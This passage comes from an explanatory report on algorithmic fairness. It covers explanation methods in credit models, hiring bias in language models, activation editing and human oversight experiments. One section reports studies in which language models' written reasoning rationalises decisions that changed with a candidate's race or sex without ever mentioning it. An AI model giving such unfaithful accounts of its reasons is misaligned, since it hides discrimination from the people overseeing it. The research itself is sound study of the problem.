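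|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode | −0.8 | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| Payment record | −3.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | −3.8 | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0.8 |

The postcode accounts for the whole gap, although it affects this applicant's result much less than the payment record does. The calculation requires data on applicants' race, even though the model does not. It also does not show whether the postcode predicts repayment well enough to justify its use.

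Whether a gap in average scores produces a gap in approvals depends on the cut-off. If the lender approves everyone who scores at least 4, approval depends only on the payment record, and 75% of each group get a loan. If the cut-off is 6, applicants need both advantages. Assuming the two are unrelated within each group, the lender then approves 45% of A and 15% of B, an impact ratio of 0.33. An analyst who cares about approvals should therefore apply the attribution method to the decision, coded as 1 or 0, rather than to the score.

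### Seven claims about explanations and fairness

The postcode example shows that a low attribution to race or sex does not guarantee equal selection rates, though some researchers have assumed it does. In *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2024) reviewed 175 articles published since 2016. They sorted the articles' claims about explanations into seven types and raised objections to each.

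| Claim | Main objections |
|---|---|
| Explanations help to achieve fairness in general | Fairness has several conflicting meanings. People can understand a model completely and still find it unfair. |
| They let people report whether a model is fair | A low attribution to race is neither necessary nor sufficient for equal outcomes. |
| They let people trace the sources of unfairness | The answer depends on a chosen definition of unfairness, and often on strong assumptions about causes. |
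| They let people reduce unfairness | Suppressing race can leave proxies in place, or remove information that helps a disadvantaged group. |
| They inform people's judgement of fairness | An auditor who cares about outcomes may not need them. Even accurate explanations can mislead people who do not understand them. |
| They make people see a system as fairer | People may come to trust an unfair system. The aim should be accurate perceptions, not favourable ones. |
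| They let people apply their own ideas of fairness | Popular tools give decision-makers no reliable sign of when to overrule the software. |

The survey distinguishes using an explanation to see unfairness from using it to change a model. Attributing the 0.8-point gap to the postcode helps someone see the unfairness, but trying to fix it by removing the postcode could fail even if the attribution was right. Deck and colleagues found that many of the claims are vague about how explanations would contribute to fairness.

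Their objection to the second claim is that a model can ignore race and still produce unequal outcomes through proxies, while a model that uses race can be fairer than one that does not. In the survey's example, applicants with money can pay for coaching and retake a standardised college entrance test, so the same mark may predict different results at college for different groups. A model that uses an applicant's group can adjust for this. A high attribution to race may therefore reflect a correction that helps the disadvantaged group, although in the United States it may also be evidence of disparate treatment. Explanations can also be manipulated to make an unfair model look fair.

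The survey is better evidence of what researchers claim than of how often explanations work. Its database search ended in September 2022, and it did not pool results on whether explanations reduced unequal outcomes. Its last three claims depend on how people react to explanations, and establishing that requires experiments with people. The claims about reporting and tracing unfairness depend first on whether an explanation describes the model accurately for every group.

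### Explanations that are less accurate for some groups

LIME's linear formula only approximates the model, and the approximation can be worse for one group than for another. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured this with fidelity, the share of people for whom the explanation's formula gives the same prediction as the model. They trained a logistic regression and a neural network on each of four datasets, then explained them with SHAP, LIME and two methods that replace the whole model with a simpler one. The gaps were generally largest when LIME explained a neural network:

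| Prediction | Records | Groups compared | Fidelity gap between groups | Worst group's shortfall from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 48,842 | Two sexes | 20.6 points | 6.9 points |
| Passing the bar exam | 20,427 | Five racial groups | 12.2 points | 21.4 points |
| Death in intensive care | 21,139 | Two sexes | 1.4 points | 0.8 points |
| Reoffending | 6,150 | Two racial groups | 2.4 points | 0.9 points |

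For the five racial groups, the gap is the average over all pairs of groups. When LIME explained the logistic regressions, no gap between groups exceeded 2.4 points, possibly because LIME's linear formula suits a linear model. The group with the least accurate explanations was not always the minority.

Such errors can make a model look fairer or less fair than it is. Write the explanation's prediction for each person as the model's prediction plus an error. Averaging over each group and subtracting gives:

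gap in the explanation = gap in the model + (average error in A − average error in B)

If a model approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, the real gap is 20 points. If the explanation's formula would approve 58% of group A and 50% of group B, its errors are −2 and +10 points, and it shows a gap of only 8 points.

Balagopalan and colleagues proved this equation as a theorem. Errors in opposite directions cancel in the average but still lower fidelity, so a large difference in fidelity between groups can occur with a small difference in average error. For the neural network that predicted income, LIME's fidelity differed by 20.6 points between the sexes, but its average error differed by only 0.8 points. The explanations were much less reliable for individuals of one sex, but by the equation they would have misstated the gap in average predictions by less than a point. The largest difference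 in average error in the study's main tests was 4.9 points, for a simple decision tree that imitated the neural network on the bar exam data.

SHAP had no fidelity gap when it used all the inputs, because Shapley values always add up to the person's score. This does not show that SHAP divides the score among the inputs equally well for every group. When the researchers limited explanations to fewer inputs, as designers often do to keep them readable, SHAP had gaps too.

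Attempts to close the gaps had mixed results. For the neural networks, training LIME's formulas to concentrate on the cases they got wrong narrowed the gaps on three of the four datasets. Balancing the groups in the data used to train the decision trees usually did not help. For the bar exam, making the neural network fairer cut the decision tree's average gap from 7.4 points to 0.8, but a second measure, based on how the tree ranked students, did not improve.

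The researchers also simulated an admissions officer who relies on predictions that come with explanations. They estimated that unequal explanations could lead to over 200 wrong decisions among 60,000 law school applicants, or about one in 300. They based their assumptions about human behaviour on experiments with a different task.

Later work has broadened this finding more than it has explained it. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022), a parallel study, compared six methods on several measures of quality. In 56% of 36 combinations of method, model and dataset, at least one measure differed significantly between groups. SHAP showed significant differences in 29.6% of its tests and LIME in 11.1%, so SHAP's advantage on fidelity does not extend to every measure. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) set out to investigate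 why LIME's explanations differ between groups, and notes that their fidelity depends on settings such as the number of altered cases.

*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) warns of "double jeopardy" in medicine, where the patients most exposed to discriminatory predictions may also get the least reliable explanations. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) reports that suppressing demographic information while training text classifiers narrowed the differences between groups in how well explanations matched people's own reasons. This is different from improving fidelity, because an explanation can match people's reasons and still misdescribe the model.

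### Finding the drivers of a gap in credit models

The most thorough test of whether explanation tools can find the causes of a gap comes from consumer lending. For *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), Blattner and Spiess at Stanford worked with FinRegLab, a nonprofit research centre, to evaluate free tools and tools from seven technology companies. They built four models that predict default from real American credit records, two of them simple and two using hundreds of inputs. At a cut-off chosen to give a predicted default rate of 5% among approved applicants, the models' impact ratios for racial and ethnic minorities ranged from 0.66 to 0.81. Credit records do not state race or ethnicity, so the researchers had to infer them.

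Six companies took part in the search for causes. Together with the free tools, they supplied 11 lists of the ten inputs that contributed most to the gap. To check a list, the researchers reweighted the applicants until an input on it had about the same distribution in both groups. If a list included bankruptcies, for instance, they would make bankruptcies about equally common among minority and other applicants. They then recalculated the impact ratio and compared the improvement with that from randomly chosen inputs.

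| Model | Average gain in impact ratio, one listed input | Average gain, one random input |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Simple neural network | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| XGBoost (many decision trees combined) | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Complex neural network | 0.14 | 0.05 |

The tools therefore helped most on the complex models, where a randomly chosen input rarely matters much. On the logistic regression, choosing any input would have produced most of the improvement.

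Whether a method included an input's effect on the model's predictions mattered more than which attribution technique it used. Eight of the lists came from methods that combined this effect with how strongly the input is related to minority status. Whether they used SHAP, LIME or something else, these methods on average beat random choice in 83% to 98% of tests, depending on the measure. The other three methods left out the effect on predictions and beat random choice in only 19% to 46% of tests. One of them selected the inputs that best predict minority status, but an input can reveal a person's group without having much effect on the score.

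A second test had less encouraging results. The researchers changed only the ten listed inputs, each in the direction that should have helped minority applicants. The gap in average predictions shrank in roughly 70% of cases, but the impact ratio improved in only 4% of cases for XGBoost and 14% for the complex neural network. Reweighting applicants by bankruptcy also changes everything that tends to go with bankruptcy, such as past defaults, whereas this test left other inputs unchanged. The inputs on a good list are therefore better understood as markers of a wider difference in credit histories than as separate causes.

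This also helps explain why good tools produced different results. The most accurate tools agreed on about eight of ten inputs for the simple models and fewer than six for the complex ones. Some of the disagreement disappeared when the researchers grouped related inputs, such as different measures of late payment. They could not check any list against the true causes, which nobody knows for real credit data.

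### Dropping inputs and searching for fairer models

The companies also had to recommend a less discriminatory but similarly accurate alternative to each model. Two recommended dropping the inputs that contributed most to the gap and retraining the model. For XGBoost, one approach reduced the gap but made predictions much worse, and the other made predictions worse without reducing the gap. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2022) concluded in an earlier account of the project, *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, that finding the drivers of a disparity may be less useful for reducing it in machine learning models than in traditional ones.

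The postcode example suggests why. If the lender deletes the postcode and retrains, the new model may recover much of the same information from the applicant's bank branch or type of mortgage. The gap would then persist, and the model would lose any information about repayment that only the postcode provided.

Automated searches did better. One method used a fairness penalty in training. Another combined such a penalty with a second model that was trained to predict applicants' group from the lending model's predictions, and trained the lending model to make those predictions less accurate. A third tried many combinations of inputs and settings without using group data, and left the lender to compare the results. Each method produced a range of models, so a lender could choose how much accuracy to give up.

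With a cut-off that approved anyone whose predicted default risk was below 20%, the original XGBoost models approved about 56% of minority applicants and 78% of others, an impact ratio of 0.72. The fairest alternatives from the three methods raised minority approvals by 10, 11 and 20 percentage points and other approvals by 2, 0 and 8 points, which brought the ratio to between 0.83 and 0.88. They also approved more people who would default, and who may not benefit from a loan they cannot repay. Among minority applicants, the rate of mistaken approvals rose by 7, 8 and 16 points.

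The improvements largely carried over to a second set of applicants with a higher share of minorities. When the companies ran new searches on that population, those without group data did almost as well as those with it.

However, dropping inputs sometimes helped the logistic regression, partly because the researchers let the computer choose replacements for them. Dropping inputs also greatly improved the impact ratio of one company's own model, though not the other main measure of disparity. The companies could not use expert knowledge to redesign some inputs because the data provider had hidden their names. An ordinary lender could do that, for example by replacing income with the ratio of debt to income. All the approvals were calculated from past records, so the study shows that fairer models were available, but not that any lender adopted one.

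Lenders may be better placed than most organisations to use such findings. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), based on 35 interviews, found that American financial institutions have a minimum set of practices for preventing discrimination that is largely absent in other fields. But Blattner and Spiess report that some lenders avoid methods that use group data in training because they fear that regulators would consider this disparate treatment. The third method avoids that problem because only the people comparing the finished models need the group data.

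A lender that finds a fairer model by automated search can still use attribution. It may have to justify the inputs that remain, and a reviewer may recognise one of them as a proxy for race that statistical tests would not detect. If the search finds no fairer model, one may still exist. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) developed a method that either produces a less discriminatory model with no loss of performance or certifies that none exists. A list of influential inputs cannot give a lender or a court that proof.

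## Can bias inside a language model be seen and removed?

A credit model uses a fixed list of inputs, and an attribution tool can assign each input a share of the score. A language model that screens job applicants has no such list because it reads the CV as running text. But it can write out reasons for its answer, which a recruiter can read without special tools. It also computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every piece of text it processes, and engineers with access to the model can record and alter them.

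*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), by Turpin, Michael, Perez and Bowman, gave an early reason to distrust a model's written reasoning. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes the basic demonstration: text that hints at a particular answer shifts the model's output, but its written reasoning never mentions the hint. A stereotype can also shift the output without being mentioned. As *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) summarises the finding, written reasoning can rationalise a biased decision without exposing its true cause.

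### A hiring test with realistic details

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, looked for this problem in hiring. They took 111 real IT CVs and changed only the name and pronouns, so that the same CV appeared to come from a Black or white, male or female candidate. A model decided whether to interview each candidate. They tested four commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and four that anyone can download (Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B and two sizes of Gemma-3). Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder of the law to several paragraphs on fair hiring.

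The instructions seemed to work with a bare prompt, and interview rates for the paired candidates differed by at most about 2 percentage points. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page. Mistral's racial gap grew from 2 points to 11. Three commercial models developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Wherever gaps appeared, they favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, though the gender gaps were generally smaller.

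An 11-point gap can be serious when few candidates pass. Mistral accepted 39.7% of candidates on average in the realistic setting, which implies rates of roughly 45% for Black and 34% for white candidates. The impact ratio for white candidates would be about 0.76, below the four-fifths threshold.

Small changes to the prompt had large and unpredictable effects. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the measurable bias, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. Deleting the language about diversity from Meta's page, which the researchers suspected was the cause, left gaps of similar size, and a description of another company, Palantir, produced gaps in the same direction. An employer that tests its model with one prompt therefore learns little about how the model will behave after someone edits the job advertisement.

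### Reasons that never mention race or sex

Some models wrote out their reasoning and still treated the paired candidates differently. Karvonen and Marks searched this reasoning for mentions of race or sex, first by keyword and then with GPT-4o, and found none. They also examined Claude 4 Sonnet's longer reasoning in a setting where it selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 CVs, the decision changed with the candidate's identity, but there was no mention of this in the reasoning for any of them.

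In one such pair, Tamika Williams got an interview and Todd Baker did not. Both explanations listed about 20 years of experience, an engineering degree and a mainly military background. According to Williams's explanation, her skills were transferable, but according to Baker's, the same background might keep him out of the top tier. Either explanation would satisfy a recruiter who read it alone, because the inconsistency is visible only when the two are compared.

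*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with CVs from the same study and seven models. The researchers' software uses one language model to propose factors that might affect the decision, rewrites each CV with and without each factor, and counts how often the decision flips in each direction. It then checks whether the tested model mentions the factor in its reasoning. The researchers called a bias unmentioned if the model mentioned the factor in no more than 30% of the flipped cases. Five of the seven models had an unmentioned preference for women, and five had one for candidates with Black-sounding names or similar cues. The gaps were 3 to 5 points.

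Models commonly leave race unmentioned, but Grok 4.1 Fast brought up a race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Mentioning race does not make a decision fair, since Grok sometimes counted an applicant's background in their favour. The method also missed 15% of the biases that the researchers secretly planted in a model.

A model's written reasoning can also show bias that doesn't affect its answer. Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, measured 11 kinds of bias in five models and found that bias in the reasoning was only loosely related to bias in the answers, with correlations mostly below 0.6. A stereotype in the reasoning is therefore weak evidence that the stereotype affected the decision. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that written reasoning can be faithful without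 mentioning a hint that influenced the answer. That may be true, but someone checking for discrimination needs to know whether race changed the result, and running the same CV under another name tests this more directly than reading the reasoning.

### Whom the models favour

The direction of hiring bias in language models has changed over time. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of invented applicants for real job postings. The only model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured white-sounding names by 2.1 points and men by 1.9. Every later model either favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.0 points, or had no significant racial gap. Most later models favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had no significant gap on race or sex.

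Training language models to follow human preferences can increase their bias against disabled job candidates, even as it increases their preference for women and Black candidates. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested 29 models on 177 occupations. Models trained to follow instructions selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than otherwise identical white ones, but disabled candidates 6% less often than others. In ten of these models, compared with versions from before that training, the advantage for women and Black candidates was about five times as large, and the penalty for disability was two and a half times as large. In the training data of one model family, Olmo-3, texts advocating equality for disabled people were 40% rarer than those advocating racial equality.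 This might explain the difference, but the study did not test it by changing the data and retraining a model.

The result also depends on what the model has to decide. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five models estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs, each in male and female versions. Every model's average estimate was higher for men, by 1.0% to 2.8%. Part of the gap came from wording, because the men's versions used adjectives such as "decisive" and the women's used ones such as "empathetic". In a smaller test with identical wording, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models that played an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four that played a senior expert. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models rated women as more hirable but recommended lower pay for them, and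 two attempts to fix this through the prompt failed. Auditors who check only interview decisions could therefore conclude that a model favours women when its salary advice works against them.

### Editing the activations

Because instructions in the prompt were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks tried to remove information about race and sex from the model's activations. If the model represents race as a direction in the space of possible activations, engineers can find that direction and move every applicant's activations to the same neutral position along it. For race, the procedure at each layer is as follows.

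1. Run the model on short invented scenarios, some with applicants from one group and some with applicants from the other. Average the activations for each group to get r₊ and r₋.
2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each number in the result by its standard deviation, so that highly variable numbers count for less, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction u.
3. Find the position of each group's average along u, and take the midpoint, b = ½(r₊·u + r₋·u).
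4. For each new activation v, calculate its position v·u and shift it to b:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

The researchers did the same for sex, and applied both shifts to every piece of text at every layer. A real activation contains thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Group A's average is (5, 5), group B's is (2, 1), and both numbers have a standard deviation of 1. The difference between the averages is (3, 4), which has length 5, so u = (0.6, 0.8). The averages lie at positions 7 and 2 along u, and b is their midpoint, 4.5.

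| | Before editing | Position along u | After editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV with a name from group A | (8, 4) | 8 | (5.9, 1.2) |
| Same CV with a name from group B | (5, 0) | 3 | (5.9, 1.2) |
| Same CV with another name from group B | (4, 1) | 3.2 | (4.78, 2.04) |

After editing, the model cannot tell the first two versions apart. The third still differs because that name also changed the activation in a direction other than u. The choice of the midpoint also matters. A simpler method instead shifts everyone to position 0, which in this example is outside the range between the two averages. In the researchers' tests, that method damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they could not give valid answers.

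Editing reduced the gaps in all four downloadable models to less than 2.5 points in every setting, and usually to less than 1. It also worked when the clue to a candidate's race was not a name but an alumni network at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, or at Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.5 points or less for Mistral and Gemma-2, and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the two Gemma-3 models.

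Editing had another side effect, which the paper discusses less. In the realistic setting, the share of candidates that the smaller Gemma-3 model accepted rose by 13.5 points, from 53.5% to 67.0%. Closing a 12-point gap by helping only the less favoured group would have raised the average by 6 points, so the model must have become more lenient towards both groups, although the paper attributes such changes mainly to the correction of bias. An employer would therefore have to reset its standard for accepting candidates.

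An advantage of this correction over changes to data, training or cut-offs is that an employer would not need to know its applicants' race to make it, because the directions came from invented scenarios. The employer would still need that data to compare selection rates afterwards. It would also need access to the model's activations, so a customer who only sends prompts to a vendor's model could not make the correction. The researchers did not edit any of the commercial models.

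Editing worked less well in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025), which tested two much smaller models. One of them favoured white and Asian applicants over Black and Latino ones, and averaging out the part of its activations that represented race reduced the bias by 37% to 57%. However, the correction could fail when the prompt had a different format or stated the applicant's race. The paper also tried to correct the model through the prompt, and the results show that a fairness score can mislead, since one instruction reduced the measured bias in hiring to zero by making the model reject every applicant.

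### What erasure leaves behind

Activation editing grew out of earlier work on concept erasure, which aims to make a trait unreadable from a model's internal numbers. The method in *Null It Out* (2020) trains a simple classifier to predict the trait, removes the direction the classifier used, and repeats until new classifiers do little better than chance. *LEACE* (2023) replaced the repetition with a single formula:

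E′ = E − W⁻¹PW(E − μ)

E is the original list of numbers, and μ is its average over everyone. W rescales the space so that the numbers vary equally in all directions, P picks out the one direction associated with the trait, and W⁻¹ undoes the rescaling. After this, both groups have the same average, and no linear formula can predict the trait better than a constant guess on the data used to fit the method. A more complex classifier may still be able to predict it.

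This guarantee has an awkward consequence if the trait is related to the outcome that the model should predict. Suppose 80 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women are qualified for a job, and a score derived from the activations is 1 point higher for qualified people of either sex. Erasure makes the overall averages equal:

| | Unqualified | Qualified | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
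| Women | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.8 |

Women now score 0.4 points more than equally qualified men. If engineers instead equalised scores between equally qualified men and women, men would score 0.4 points more overall. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proved that this conflict is general. When the trait and the outcome are associated, no method can equalise the averages both overall and within each outcome group without destroying the linear signal that predicts the outcome. Tests on face photographs and chest X-rays confirmed that erased traits remained readable within outcome groups. The tests did not include hiring, but choosing which averages to equalise resembles choosing between demographic parity and equal treatment of the qualified.

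Karvonen and Marks largely avoid this conflict because they estimated their directions from scenarios in which race and sex were unrelated to qualifications. Their edit is meant to make the model treat the same CV alike under different names, not to equalise selection rates among real applicants. Proxies such as employment gaps can still work against women.

### Removing features that people can recognise

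A direction such as u is a list of numbers that a reader can't interpret. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tried to break activations into parts that a person could name. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few features from a large set. Many of these features respond to something narrow, such as words associated with women.

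The researchers tested the method on a classifier that reads short biographies and decides whether the person is a professor or a nurse. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender alone. They identified 67 features that influenced its answers, looked at the texts that activated each one, and judged 55 irrelevant to the profession. They then switched off those 55 and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

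| Classifier | Correct profession | Answer matches gender | Correct profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features switched off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Switched off, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Answers unrelated to gender would match it 50% of the time. The repaired classifier came close to that, and did almost as well as one trained on balanced data, although the researchers had no biographies of male nurses or female professors to train it with. Reweighting could not have achieved this, because it cannot give more weight to people missing from the records. But the model was tiny by current standards, and a person had to judge every feature. The task also had an obvious right answer, whereas it is harder to say whether a feature that responds to career breaks is relevant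 to a job.

Removing the wrong features can increase bias. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025), the best way to reduce racial bias was to remove features that an attribution method had linked to the model's biased answers. Removing features that merely correlated with race was counterproductive. The pattern reversed for stereotypes about education, where removing the features selected by attribution increased the measure of bias by 75.5%. Engineers therefore have to test how each removal affects the model's decisions.

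### Equal answers from unequal activations

A model can treat paired applicants equally while its activations differ by race. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026), a preliminary draft, reports this for mortgage decisions. Its main model, Gemma-3 12B, approved applicants with Black-sounding and white-sounding names at equal rates, but the difference between the model's activations for the two groups grew through most of its layers. Adding an amplified version of that difference to the activations flipped nearly all decisions of some kinds. Tripathy and Buckmann could not trace the difference to particular features with sparse autoencoders.

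*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) measured how strongly a model's activations pointed in a direction associated with expertise. It reports that stating a user's sex, race or income could shift this measure even when the answers were no more or less complex. The evidence on race and sex is uncertain, because a caption in the paper reports no significant differences for either.

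This evidence alone does not justify calling such a model discriminatory. Tripathy and Buckmann added the difference at 5 to 40 times its normal strength, which shows that someone could push the model into biased decisions but does not show that it makes them in ordinary use. They also produced consistent bias by retraining fewer than 6,000 of the model's parameters, so a test of the original model is weak evidence about a version that an employer has adapted to its own data.

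Reading and editing activations remains a research technique in hiring. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) describes a tool for auditors to inspect a hiring model this way as a "speculative application". Karvonen and Marks concede that their prompts left out detailed job descriptions and much else from real hiring. None of the researchers discussed here measured outcomes for real applicants, so their results do not show whether editing changed who got an interview or a job.

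## Do explanations lead the people who use a biased system to fairer decisions?

A recruiter or loan officer can usually overrule a software recommendation. If the recommendation comes with an explanation, they may see that an applicant's score was lowered for a bad reason, such as attending a women's college, and decide differently. The EU AI Act relies partly on such checks, since it requires human oversight of high-risk systems to prevent or minimise risks to fundamental rights.

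Explanations can fail to make decisions fairer in two ways. Users may miss the bias because the explanation hides it or makes it look sensible. Or they may notice the bias but overrule the wrong cases, rejecting sound recommendations and accepting bad ones. Researchers call following bad recommendations over-reliance. To find out whether explanations help, an experiment has to compare the decisions of people who see them with those of people who get the same recommendations without them. Asking users whether the system is fair is not enough, since those who call it unfair may still do what it recommends.

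### Professionals who had a warning

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the largest of these experiments. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. The applicants were 528 members of the public who had added up sets of four numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for a job, and played a game in which they received money and chose how much to give back, as a stand-in for a loan. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The professionals earned more if the person they chose had done more sums or returned more money.

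A group of 460 professionals chose without software, 474 had advice from a "fair" model that did not use sex or nationality, and 477 had advice from a "generic" model that used both. The generic model strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Both models gave each applicant an overall grade and a separate grade for each characteristic. The researchers told the professionals whether their model used sex and nationality, and warned users of the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

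The professionals followed the generic model, which was discriminatory, as readily as the fair one. They did not follow either very closely, choosing an applicant whose overall grade was two steps higher only about 55% of the time. Even so, the models changed who benefited. Professionals without software favoured women over men with similar characteristics. This preference disappeared among those who used the fair model and became a preference for men among those who used the generic model. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair model did not reduce bias over nationality.

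Every professional who received advice also saw the grades for each characteristic, so the experiment cannot show whether the grades made decisions better or worse. But reasons and an explicit warning together did not stop professionals from passing on a model's bias. Most participants would have earned more by always following the model, whichever one they had, so resisting the bias also cost them money. In interviews and workshops afterwards, 13 of the professionals said that in their jobs they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and that they wanted better guidance on when to overrule software. The Commission's own summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), concludes that human oversight is not enough to prevent discrimination. It recommends clear guidelines and giving decision-makers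 data on their own performance and possible biases.

### Reasons that hide the bias

The professionals at least knew which model used sex. Users of a real system often see only its stated reasons, which may leave sex out. Kuhl and Bush (2025), in *When Bias Backfires*, built such a system. Participants played a hiring manager and chose between two candidates 60 times: 20 times alone, 20 times with an "AI assistant", and 20 times alone again. Each candidate had a photograph and scores for experience, education, references and soft skills. In each round, 14 of the 20 pairs were a man and a woman. For these pairs, the assistant always recommended the man to half of the participants and always recommended the woman to the other half. Some participants also got a counterfactual explanation, such as that the other candidate would have won with a higher education score.

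These explanations were untrue. The assistant chose by sex, then justified the choice with a score on which the rejected candidate was lower. The researchers had paired the candidates so that such a score always existed. A system that compares people on several criteria can usually give a respectable reason for a biased choice, as the language model did when it gave Todd Baker and Tamika Williams different verdicts on the same CV.

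Only 8 of the 294 participants whose answers passed the quality checks reported a systematic bias. A few more may have noticed it without mentioning it, since the researchers asked only an optional, open question about whether participants had noticed anything. When the candidates had similar qualifications, participants followed about 70% of the recommendations, with averages from 63% to 75% across the four groups. Explanations had no significant effect on these averages or on trust in the assistant.

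In the final round, participants who had seen no explanations now leaned towards the sex that the assistant had favoured, while those who had seen explanations leaned towards the other. Kuhl and Bush suggest that the explanations made people react against the assistant, perhaps because they partly sensed its bias. The finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it, because it is based on only 130 participants, with 31 to 37 in each group. The sample was this small because the analysis used only choices between candidates with equal total scores. Leaning the other way is also not obviously fairer, since it favours one sex over equally qualified members of the other.

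### Seeing the bias and following it

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested whether explanations that reveal a model's bias lead people to fairer decisions. They asked 350 American lay people to judge whether loan applicants would repay on time. The researchers took real loans from the lending website Prosper and gave the borrowers invented sexes so that men repaid more often. They trained some models on these data using the applicant's sex, and others using the applicant's college instead, which was a proxy for sex because some of the colleges were women's colleges. In each set of ten applicants, the model recommended three of the five men and two of the five women, an impact ratio of 0.67. Some participants also saw a chart of how much each input had counted for or against the applicant.

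When sex was an input, explanations made people more aware of the bias, and they rated the model's fairness 0.89 points lower on a five-point scale. When the college was an input, the rating did not change significantly. But in both cases, people who saw explanations made less fair decisions than people who did not. They approved about as many men, but their approval rate for women was 13 percentage points lower when sex was an input and 7 points lower when the college was.

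The people who saw sex in the chart therefore recognised the bias and followed the advice more closely, which neither kind of failure described above would predict. Participants' comments suggest some reasons. Those without explanations judged colleges by their own ideas of prestige, but some with explanations adopted the model's assessment and wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". One participant, who had been told about the bias, wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

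Participants in the study could give a neutral answer, which the researchers counted as agreement with the model. Someone who was troubled by the model's rejection of a woman and declined to judge her was therefore counted as rejecting her, which may exaggerate how far people adopted the bias. Explanations also made decisions 2 to 4 points more accurate, but the researchers had made repayment depend on sex, so people could become more accurate by discriminating rather than by judging individuals better.

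Wang, Liang and Yin, in *The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness*, found a similar effect for race. Their participants acted as travel agents and bid for a night in New York flats, using real Airbnb listings. Each client had a budget of $200 or $250. If the host accepted the bid, the agent earned half of the difference between the budget and the bid, and otherwise earned nothing. The best bid was therefore the lowest price the host would accept, which a model predicted for them. Black hosts charged an average of $135, compared with $162 for white hosts with similar listings. One version of the model reproduced such differences, and the researchers trained another to make similar predictions for both races. Some participants saw colours, based on SHAP, showing how each feature of a listing raised or lowered the prediction. With the more biased model, the colours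 showed that having a Black host lowered it considerably.

The researchers expressed each bid as a share of the budget and subtracted a participant's average for white hosts from the average for Black hosts, so zero means equal treatment. Among the 459 participants with valid data, those without a model bid about equally for Black and white hosts. The median difference was −0.004 for users of the less biased model and −0.082 for users of the more biased one, or about $16 less for Black hosts on a budget of $200. Across both models, the median was −0.011 without explanations and −0.023 with them. Each participant also bid on two nearly identical listings, one with a Black host and one with a white host. The median difference between these bids was 0 without explanations and −0.036 with them, or about $7 less for the Black host.

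Across all the listings, explanations changed the median much less than the model's bias did. For the two nearly identical listings, explanations changed it more than the bias did, since the medians there were −0.008 for users of the less biased model and −0.032 for users of the more biased one. The effect of explanations was statistically significant only when the researchers combined the users of both models, and not among users of the more biased model alone.

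To see how the bias spread, the researchers measured how far the model moved each bid:

influence = (bid − average bid without a model) ÷ (model's prediction − average bid without a model)

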